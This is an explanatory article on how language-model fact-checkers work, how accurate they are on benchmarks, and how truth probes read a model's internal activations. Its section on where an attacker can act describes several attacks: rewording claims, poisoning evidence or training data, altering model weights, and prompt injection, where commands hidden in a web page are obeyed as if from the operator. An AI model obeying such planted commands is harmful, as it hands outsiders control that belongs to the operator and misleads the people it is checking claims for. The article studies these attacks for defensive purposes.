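# Claim verification and fact-checking by language models, and how it can be manipulated

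## How a language model checks a factual claim

Claim verification, which journalists call fact-checking, is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact employ people to do this. Human checkers cannot keep pace with what appears online, so researchers have built software to help, and the newest runs on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models are part of purpose-built fact-checking systems, while others answer users who ask whether a post is true. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, that Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking partners with user-written notes, which they think makes automated checking more important.

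A model can get a claim wrong by accident or because somebody has interfered. The ways of interfering depend on how the model checks the claim.

### Memory and search

A language model can judge a claim without looking anything up, using only its parametric knowledge. This is whatever it can state from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted by training on text. Alternatively, the system around the model can use retrieval, which means searching the web or a fixed collection of documents and giving the model the results to compare with the claim.

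A model's parametric knowledge stops at the date of its training text. For example, a new antenna raised the height of the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres in March 2022 (Euronews, 2022), but a model trained mostly on earlier text may well still give 324. Retrieval fixes this if the search finds a recent page, but the verdict then depends on pages that other people wrote. A model with search also still draws on its parametric knowledge, and when a retrieved page contradicts that knowledge, its answer may match either one.

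### The steps of a check

In their survey, Liu and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into four stages: detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. Some recent systems also split the claim into parts before searching for evidence. One of the survey's examples, "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France", illustrates each step.

The system starts by choosing what to check. A claim qualifies if it is specific enough to check and if a false version could do harm or shape opinion. "The Eiffel Tower is beautiful" is not specific enough. The claim about the tower's height is, but a false version would hardly hurt anyone, so a system scanning a news feed might skip it. A chatbot doesn't make this choice, because the user has already picked the claim.

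The system then splits the claim into sub-claims, simpler statements that it can check one at a time. Here, the sub-claims are that the Eiffel Tower has a certain height and that nothing else in France is taller. One good source is enough to establish the tower's height. A single counterexample can disprove the second sub-claim, but supporting it requires a complete list, or a source whose author has compiled one.

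Then the system searches for evidence. Older checkers compared the claim with a fixed collection of documents, looking for shared words or similar meaning, and passed the best matches to a small classifier. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on checkers with live web search, describes newer systems in which a language model interprets the claim, writes the search queries and summarises the results as evidence. The wording of a query can already cause errors, since a search for the tallest "tower" in France brings up different pages from a search for the tallest "structure". Ou and colleagues also note that a search-enabled version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could often take a shortcut by retrieving a professional fact-checker's article on the same claim, including the verdict.

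The model then weighs what the search found. Sources may disagree or measure different things. The Council on Vertical Urbanism's *Eiffel Tower* page, for instance, gives 330 metres to the tip and 300 metres for "architectural" height, which leaves out antennas. The model then produces a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", and many systems add a justification, a short text that explains the verdict.

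Ou and colleagues put the whole process into one line:

f(c, E(c)) = (y, j)

Here c is the claim, E(c) the evidence retrieved for it, f the checker, y the verdict and j the justification. For a model working from memory alone, E(c) is empty. In their version, y is 0 if the checker judges the claim true and 1 otherwise, which leaves no value for "undecided", and they removed claims with that label from their tests. The checker takes both c and E(c) as input, so a change in the claim's wording can alter both the text the model judges and the pages the search finds.

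### Checking the Eiffel Tower

Liu and colleagues write that a robust system should find sources showing that buildings such as Tour First are now taller than the Eiffel Tower. But Tour First, an office block in La Défense, west of Paris, is 231 metres tall, 99 metres shorter than the Eiffel Tower.

The claim is still false if "structure" is read broadly, though not because of Tour First. The Millau Viaduct, a motorway bridge in the south, has a maximum height of 343 metres, according to France.fr's tourist page *The Viaduc de Millau*, and some of the country's radio masts are even taller.

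| What counts as a structure | Tallest in France | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anything built, including masts that cables hold upright | Radio masts at Allouis and Rosnay, about 350 m | Refuted |
| Anything that stands without cables | Millau Viaduct, 343 m | Refuted |
| Towers and buildings only | Eiffel Tower, 330 m | Supported |

So a checker that relied on the sentence about Tour First would return "refuted". That verdict is right on the broad reading, but the justification would be false, and anyone scoring only verdicts would mark the answer correct.

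If "structure" is read narrowly to mean towers and buildings, the correct verdict is "supported", but one retrieved page with the mistake about Tour First is enough to change the verdict to "refuted". A page without a mistake can also cause this error. Paris La Défense's *TotalEnergies Takes Possession of The Link, Its New Headquarters* calls The Link, a 242-metre office building, "France's tallest tower". In a business district "tower" means an office block, so the phrase misleads only a reader or model that takes it to include the Eiffel Tower.

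A checker can also make the opposite error. France.fr lists 343 metres as the viaduct's maximum height and, further down, 245 metres for its tallest column. A checker that picked up the 245 and found nothing about radio masts would conclude that the Eiffel Tower is taller. The page also puts the viaduct 19 metres above the tower, which is out of date because the gap shrank to 13 when the antenna went up. The viaduct is still higher, so the verdict doesn't change here, but it would have if the two heights had been close enough.

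### FEVER and the verdict labels

The three usual verdicts come from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) that set the form of the task for most later research. It contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes in ways that changed the meaning. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and recorded the sentences that justified each Supported or Refuted label. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people also found some of these claims hard to label.

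FEVER's key difference from earlier tests of whether one text follows from another is that the system has to find the evidence itself, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), an account of the competition that followed. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) reports that about 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and that for 12% of claims the sentences are on different pages. The competition's main score gives credit for a supported or refuted claim only if the system also retrieves a complete set of evidence. This rule excludes lucky guesses, which were common. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built got 51% of labels right, but only 32% with the correct evidence.

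Two features of FEVER matter for attacks. First, its labels record agreement with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, so a claim that repeats an error from that copy counts as true in the dataset. Second, the people who wrote the claims used phrases such as "did not" more often in refuted ones, and Liu and colleagues describe work showing that classifiers had learned to use such cues instead of the evidence.

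Later datasets have stayed close to this scheme. AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 claims that professional organisations had already checked, adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. That label would suit the Eiffel Tower claim fairly well, because the verdict depends so much on one word.

### Two meanings of factual consistency

In one of the two senses in which researchers use "factual consistency", a model is consistent if it gives the same answer to a question however the question is worded. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers Edinburgh when prompted for where the painter Anne Redpath passed away, but London when prompted for where her life ended. They gave models several wordings of each fact and measured the share of pairs of wordings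 on which the answers agreed. If a model answers Edinburgh to two wordings and London to a third, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is 1/3.

The models tested are old and their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that search made answers more consistent. The scores measure how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. Atlas, a small model that retrieved passages from Wikipedia, scored 0.74 with retrieval and 0.60 without. A version of Meta's LLaMA with almost 200 times as many parameters scored 0.71 without search. Search probably helps because different wordings lead to the same passage, and the model bases its answer on that passage. However, a model that answered London every time would score a perfect 1, and Atlas gave the correct answer to every wording for only 42% of facts. A stricter definition is more useful for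 fact-checking, where a model is factually consistent about something if it gives the same correct answer however and wherever anyone asks.

The other sense comes from work on summaries, where a text is factually consistent if everything in it agrees with a given source. A summary of the France.fr page that said the viaduct is 13 metres taller than the Eiffel Tower would be true but factually inconsistent, because the page gives the difference as 19 metres.

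A forged web page shows how the two senses differ. A checker that accurately reports what the forgery says agrees with its source, and its justification will look sound to anyone who compares it with the page. But the forgery has changed the checker's answer without changing the fact. An attack on factual consistency, in the stricter sense above, is a deliberate intervention that changes a model's answer about a chosen claim while the facts stay the same.

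### Where an attacker can act

Manipulation has four possible targets: the claim and the evidence, which appear in the formula, and the model's weights and its operator's instructions, which are both part of the checker f. Different people have access to each target.

- Weights: the developer controls them directly. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can also train it further and pass on the altered copy. An outsider with no access can try training-data poisoning, which means publishing false text in the hope that a future training run will collect it.
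- Claim: anyone who writes a post that a system will check, or who types the question, chooses its wording. Ou and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only what goes into the checker and what comes out, and who can practise on a substitute beforehand.
- Evidence: anyone can publish a web page, and many people can edit a wiki or add files to a company's document store. Placing false material there for a checker to find is evidence poisoning.
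- Operator's instructions: the company running a chatbot usually puts a text of its own, the system prompt, ahead of each conversation. Staff with the right access can rewrite it in minutes. Users normally cannot.

These boundaries do not always hold. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection among the threats to model-based checkers. An attacker hides commands in text that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator. This may give someone who can only publish a page some of the operator's power. The survey also warns about agents, which are models that browse and use tools over many steps, because a mistake at one step can carry over into the next.

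Researchers disagree about how realistic evidence attacks are. Ou and colleagues study attacks on claims instead, partly because they consider evidence hard to control when a system searches the open web. Of the 53 attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogue, 38 target the claim, 13 target the evidence, and two construct new pairs of claim and evidence to expose weaknesses in trained checkers. Evidence is hard to control if an attacker has to alter Wikipedia or a newspaper's archive, but this argument is weaker if the attacker only has to publish something new. The difficult part is then getting the page to rank in search results, which should be much easier in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist.

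### What counts as a successful attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the checker gives the wrong verdict the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues also list a looser measure, the system fail rate, which counts any wrong verdict. If an attacker wants a checker to endorse a false claim, and it answers "not enough evidence" when it should have answered "refuted", the error counts toward the system fail rate but not the attack success rate. The definition of attack success rate varies between papers. Ou and colleagues, whose checkers have only two verdicts to choose from, count every wrong verdict that meets their conditions for a valid attack.

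Those conditions exist because rewording a claim can change whether it is true. In the Eiffel Tower example, on the broad reading, replacing "structure" with "tower" changes the verdict from refuted to supported, correctly, because the new sentence is true. If y\*(c) is the true label of a claim c and c′ is the reworded version, an attack is valid only if y\*(c′) = y\*(c) and the checker's verdict on c′ differs from that label. Without the first condition, the success rate would include cases where the checker correctly judged a different claim.

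This is hard to test. When Ou and colleagues search for rewordings, they require the old and new sentences to be close in meaning and to follow from each other. In the final count, they accept sentences that are less close in meaning, as long as the two do not contradict each other. Human reviewers look at the cases that missed the stricter standard. This review is necessary because the swap above could pass the looser automatic tests, since "tallest tower" is close in meaning to "tallest structure" and does not contradict it.

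The share of attacks that validly succeed depends heavily on whether the claim's meaning is checked during the search. When Ou and colleagues ran this check, 42.1% of verdicts flipped and 36.6% of attacks counted as valid successes. When they kept only the final check, 43.3% of verdicts flipped, but valid successes fell to 23.1%. Nearly half of the flipped verdicts in that second test came from claims that no longer meant the same thing or otherwise broke the rules. Attacks on the weights, the evidence or the operator's instructions avoid this problem because they leave the claim unchanged.

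## How accurate fact-checking systems are when nobody attacks them

Fact-checking systems get many claims wrong even when nobody attacks them, so the harm from an attack is only the errors it adds. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, one of the newest systems gives the right verdict on about three in four claims. Scores are much lower when a system must also find adequate evidence. On some other collections, good systems do little better than guessing.

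### What AVeriTeC measures

For each claim in the AVeriTeC dataset, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web pages older than the claim, and chose a verdict. Two competitions have used the dataset. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, in which each system received a claim, details such as its date, and a store of about 1,000 web addresses to search. The store held the annotators' sources, ordinary search results and, as distractors, results for altered versions of the claim.

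A correct verdict earns credit only if the evidence is adequate. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many of them the system's evidence supports. The share of supported facts is the recall, r, and the score over N claims is

AVeriTeC score = (number of claims with a correct verdict and r > 0.5) / N

For example, if the annotators' evidence contains four facts and the system's pages support two of them, r is exactly 0.5 and a correct verdict gets no credit.

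The winning system, from the Czech Technical University, scored 33.17%, compared with 20.23% for the organisers' baseline. Stronger systems were possible in 2025, because entrants had to use models with public weights, run them on one graphics card with 23 GB of memory, and take no more than a minute per claim on average.

The winner of the first competition scored 63%, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, but that score is not comparable with those from the second. The first competition had no such hardware limits, and its organisers judged evidence by how many words it shared with the annotators' text. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, by the second competition's winners, Ullrich and Drchal (2025), gives the 2025 results under both the old and new scoring methods. Their system scores 0.41 under the old method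 and 0.33 under the new one. The baseline scores 0.50 and 0.20, so the old method would have ranked it above every other system in their table. The first competition's organisers had found almost no correlation between the old score and people's ratings of the evidence. The new score is better but still rough, with a correlation of about 0.4 with ratings of how fully a system's evidence covers the annotators'.

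Many researchers instead report plain accuracy, with no condition on the evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports the newest such result. Its system, SkillCheck, lets a model consult written procedures based on the guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers while it searches and decides. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it got 76.9% of 491 AVeriTeC claims right. A program that always answered "refuted" would get about 61% on that part of the dataset. SkillCheck's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 47.7 when averaged equally over the four verdicts, because it did badly on some of the rarer ones.

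A 2026 competition extended the task to claims combining text and an image. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a winning score of 0.5455 and a baseline of 0.1136. Entrants could use commercial models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a recall of 0.3 was enough for credit, so the winning score doesn't show that claims with images are easier to verify than claims in text alone.

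### Accuracy on unfamiliar claims

A system's developers usually test it on the benchmark they built it for. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the 2025 AVeriTeC winner, AIC CTU, and the third-placed system, SANCTUARY. They used four benchmarks: AVeriTeC, SciFact (biomedical claims written by experts, checked against research abstracts), ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate, checked against 394,269 abstracts) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia). The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the models.

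| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANCTUARY | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with keyword search | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Word-frequency classifier, no evidence | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Random guessing | 27.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.2 |

SANCTUARY did as well on SciFact as on AVeriTeC, but its score fell 34 points on ClimateCheck, to two points above random guessing. A simple classifier that used only the words of the claim beat it by 23 points.

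Part of the reason is that people posting about melting ice use slang and hashtags, while scientists writing abstracts use technical terms, so a search often returns irrelevant papers. Claims and their correct evidence share about half as many words in ClimateCheck as in AVeriTeC. Irrelevant evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence would. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 53.9% of ClimateCheck claims right from memory and 34.5% with search results.

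The simple classifier also had an advantage because Usmanova and colleagues trained it on ClimateCheck's own claims. It could learn which wordings tend to go with which verdict, as earlier classifiers did with "did not" in FEVER. Its 60% therefore shows a weakness in the benchmark as well as in the systems it beat.

Stronger models still depend on good search, and poor results can make them less accurate than no results. Usmanova and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 81.0% right with no evidence, 38.1% with passages from a basic keyword search and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence. The sample is small, and the claims are old enough that published fact-checks of them may have been in the model's training text. They also told the model to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, so "not enough evidence" may often have been the right answer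 given three poor passages. It still counted as an error if the annotators had found better ones.

### More roles and larger models

A checker might improve with a larger model, or with several copies of a model arguing about the claim. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving every set-up the same passages for each claim, usually eight. These combined the annotators' evidence with passages from other claims on related topics. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 35%.

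The most elaborate set-up was a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose quotations that support or undermine the claim. Code checks that the quotations appear in the passages, and a third model role, the auditor, judges what each one shows without knowing how the proposer interpreted it. Code then works out the verdict from the remaining quotations. If none remain, the Tribunal gives no verdict, which the researchers scored as "not enough information".

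| Set-up | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| The same model, majority of five answers | 196 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 156 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion parameters | 99 |
| Tribunal, six combinations of models | 153 to 164 |
| Smallest model, overruled by a Tribunal of the same model when it reached a verdict | 195 |

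The smallest model, a version of Qwen, beat the larger ones because it gave a definite verdict more often. It answered "not enough information" 93 times, against 151 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. The larger Qwen's definite verdicts were right slightly more often, 81% of the time against 75%. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen judged the claim supported, as the annotators had, and the larger one did not.

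The instructions arguably called for that strictness. Pavlíček and colleagues developed them with the smallest model, and ran all the models in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models check facts worse, and it doesn't cover the strongest commercial models. But it does show that a checker's accuracy can depend on how much proof it requires as well as on how well it reads.

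The extra roles added little accuracy for the computing they used. Asking the small model five times gained ten correct verdicts, and letting the Tribunal overrule it gained nine with a similar amount of computing. Changing only the order of the passages changed whether the answer was right on 8% of claims.

The researchers also removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages about other claims. The small model still called 43 of the 300 claims supported, refuted or conflicting, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen did so for 21. A Tribunal made up of the small model refuted "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" by quoting an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365. The code accepted the quotation because it was genuine.

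### Where the errors come from

A wrong verdict can come from missing evidence, from misuse of the evidence, or from a claim that the evidence doesn't settle.

Usmanova and colleagues describe a retrieval error in checking the claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search found a figure of 70%, which came from a different group in the trial, so the system answered "refuted" although the annotators' verdict was "supported". Replacing search results with the annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of the study's two Llama models by 14 to 22 points, depending on the benchmark.

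Fact-checking systems can still make reasoning errors after they find the right evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safeguard rejected that verdict because no passage supported the claim, and replaced it with "not enough information".

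When the researchers limited the search to a small store of relevant passages, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could settle. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide in 15 cases, and a safeguard overturned its verdict in 18. When the same system had to search the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Search therefore matters most when the evidence is hard to find, but better search cannot fix errors made after the evidence is found. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that needs no search because it compares claims with a supplied document. The checker scored 79.51 out of 100 on a public test of that task, level with the best published system.

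Some claims have no clear verdict. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim from November 2020, "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators chose the label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. No system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on claims with this label or on claims labelled as having not enough evidence. These two kinds of claim together made up about 6% of the test, so a system that never used either label lost little of its overall score. In the image competition, the winner scored 0.29 on conflicting claims and zero on those without enough evidence.

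### Scores for written explanations

A checker's justification can score well without being useful. CheckThat!, a yearly set of fact-checking competitions, had a 2026 task in which systems wrote a full fact-checking article. They received the claim, a human fact-checker's verdict and the sources, so the results measure how well systems write, not how accurately they judge claims. The score averaged four measures: agreement with a human-written article, citation precision, citation recall, and the share of the sources cited.

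Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, scored 0.484 and came second, 0.062 behind the winner. Their system filled a fixed template with a sentence copied from each source. When they had a 30-billion-parameter model write the articles instead, the score in their own tests fell by 0.070. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, came third with 0.428, compared with 0.272 for a baseline that used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Nearly all of their gain came from citing 90% of the sources instead of 33%. They did this partly by adding a sentence that listed sources with little or no usable text, so a long list of citations is poor evidence that a system used what it cites.

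### Accuracy when few claims are false

The usefulness of a checker also depends on what share of the claims it checks are false. In the 2025 AVeriTeC test, 71.9% of the claims were refuted, partly because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful. The share would probably be far lower for a system that scans ordinary posts.

As an illustration, suppose a checker is right on 85% of true claims and 85% of false claims, and that 10 claims in every 100 are false. On average, it would produce these results:

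| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as false | 8.5 | 13.5 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 1.5 | 76.5 | 78 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Out of 100 claims, 10 of which are false, the checker flags 22. Only 8.5 of those 22 are false, so about 61% of its warnings are mistaken. It is right on 85 claims overall. A program that called every claim true would be right on 90 but would catch none of the false ones.

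In general, if a is the accuracy on both kinds of claim and p is the share of claims that are false, the share of warnings that are correct is

ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

If 71.9% of claims were false, as in AVeriTeC, 94% of the same checker's warnings would be right. If only 10% were false, it would need to be 90% accurate for half of its warnings to be right. People who ask a chatbot about a post often have some reason to doubt it, so the share of false claims in their questions is probably between 10% and 71.9%.

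### Disagreement between fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers generally agree on claims that are plainly true or false. They disagree more often on claims that are partly true or misleading, and their organisations use different rating scales. This limits how well anyone can measure a system's accuracy. If two competent fact-checkers disagreed on 10 claims in 100, a system that always matched one of them would score 90% against the other's labels.

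AVeriTeC reduces this problem by having a second annotator judge each claim from the collected evidence. If the two verdicts differ, other annotators repeat the process, and the dataset excludes the claim if the verdicts differ again. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the disputed claims that a fact-checking system would encounter in use.

Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors from their four benchmarks, and both models attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. If that share held for a system with 70% accuracy, about 11 of its 30 points of error would be open to dispute. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and only models classified the errors. Usmanova and colleagues treat differences of less than about five points as possible label noise. SkillCheck's gains of 2.2 to 4.8 points over the system it builds on fall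 within that margin, although most of them were statistically significant.

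## Truth directions: how models represent whether a claim is true

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read the numbers it computes before it gives a verdict on a claim. For simple claims, these numbers separate true statements from false ones, and a small classifier called a truth probe can use them to predict whether a new statement is true. A probe might therefore reveal that a manipulated model has called a claim false while representing it internally as true. Probes work very well on short statements of fact, but they are much less reliable on claims that involve counting or arithmetic, and they miss some kinds of lie.

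### How a probe reads a statement

The model splits a statement into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually read the vector at the last token, often the full stop, because only that position can hold information from the whole sentence.

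If h is that vector, the probe calculates

p(true) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts a score x into a number between 0 and 1, and turns a score of 0 into 0.5. To train the probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model and adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged. This method is called logistic regression. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving h in that direction raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

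A simpler method needs no gradual adjustment:

w = (mean of h for true statements) − (mean of h for false statements)

Suppose a model had only two activations, with the invented values below, and b is 0. A probe trained on the two sentences without "not" gets w = (0.5, 1) − (−0.5, −1) = (1, 2). A probe trained on all four gets w = (1, 0), because the second activation averages to zero for both true and false statements.

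| Statement | Correct label | h | p(true), trained on the first two | p(true), trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (0.5, 1) | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Paris is in Spain | False | (−0.5, −1) | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | (0.5, −1) | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−0.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The first probe classifies the sentences it was trained on correctly and with high confidence, but misclassifies both negated sentences. The second classifies all four correctly, with lower confidence.

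Most studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement outscores every false one, and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in reverse, as the first probe does with the negated sentences.

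### The failure on negated statements

Real probes make this mistake too. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could classify statements on topics absent from the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter Meta model and added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative sentences got 81% to 83% of scientific facts right, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. Adding the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

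Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. The resulting probes usually did this by detecting which sentence contained the negation, and their accuracy was 50% to 57%.

Later that year, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported better results with simpler statements and larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean. Training on statements together with their opposites also made probes transfer better to new topics.

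Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. One, t_G, points from false to true in every sentence. The other, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate a statement's activations as

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The invented values in the table follow this formula, with t_G = (0.5, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). In affirmative sentences τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on those has no way to tell the two directions apart.

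### Different layers, harder claims and changed instructions

Bürger and colleagues read activations at a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained separate probes at every layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Task | What checking the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
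| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting matches among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan |
| F4 | Counting matches among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo |
| F5 | Two separate counts among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Italy and 1 is in Peru, from a list of six |
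| A1 to A3 | One, two or three arithmetic operations | 37 + 15 = 52 |

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on F0 that were nearly perfect on F0 from layer 4 onward. On the negated statements of F1, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but those from the middle layers classified F1 well. If the probes had been tested only on F0, layer 4 would have seemed as good a place to read truth as any later layer.

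The early probes may have detected how closely words are associated rather than whether a claim is true. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects association would label both sentences true and be wrong about the second. The strengths of Bürger and colleagues' two directions changed across layers in a way that fits this explanation. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G was stronger than t_P, which was weakening. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

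Harder tasks caused a more lasting problem. Probes trained and tested on F3 reached an AUROC of about 1, but those trained and tested on F4 reached only about 0.8. The drop came as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can avoid counting by checking whether both are in the named country. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, barely above chance. In arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and a probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

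The model may not have worked out the answer by the last token, or it may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Harder statements were also longer, which could have contributed. The limit matters for fact-checking because many real claims depend on a total, a ranking or a comparison. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France" is closer to F4 than to F0.

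Instructions also changed the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for F0 to F2 were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained on statements without the instruction then did much worse on F0 and F1 in some layers, and consistently worse on F3 to F5. But the instruction helped some probes generalize. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to F0, F1 and F2 without it but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Replacing the question with four random words changed the directions less and did not improve generalization.

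A probe trained on bare sentences could therefore misread the same claim in a chatbot's conversation, though this does not always happen. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain text did almost as well on simple statements in chat format as a probe trained in that format, which scored about 0.98.

### Logic and question answering

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes generalize better in more capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B.

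This is a low bar, since an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. The researchers also read activations from only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12 or 13, where t_P is still strong, so some of the failures could be due to the choice of layer rather than the model's ability.

Probes did better in Bao and colleagues' other tests. After training on both affirmative and negated statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B could classify pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did worse with "or". They also worked on exam and trivia questions. Wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt hardly affected them, which suggests that they were responding to the final answer. As a control, the researchers gave the model random weights. Probes then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the separation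 between true and false statements comes from the model's training.

They also used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right.

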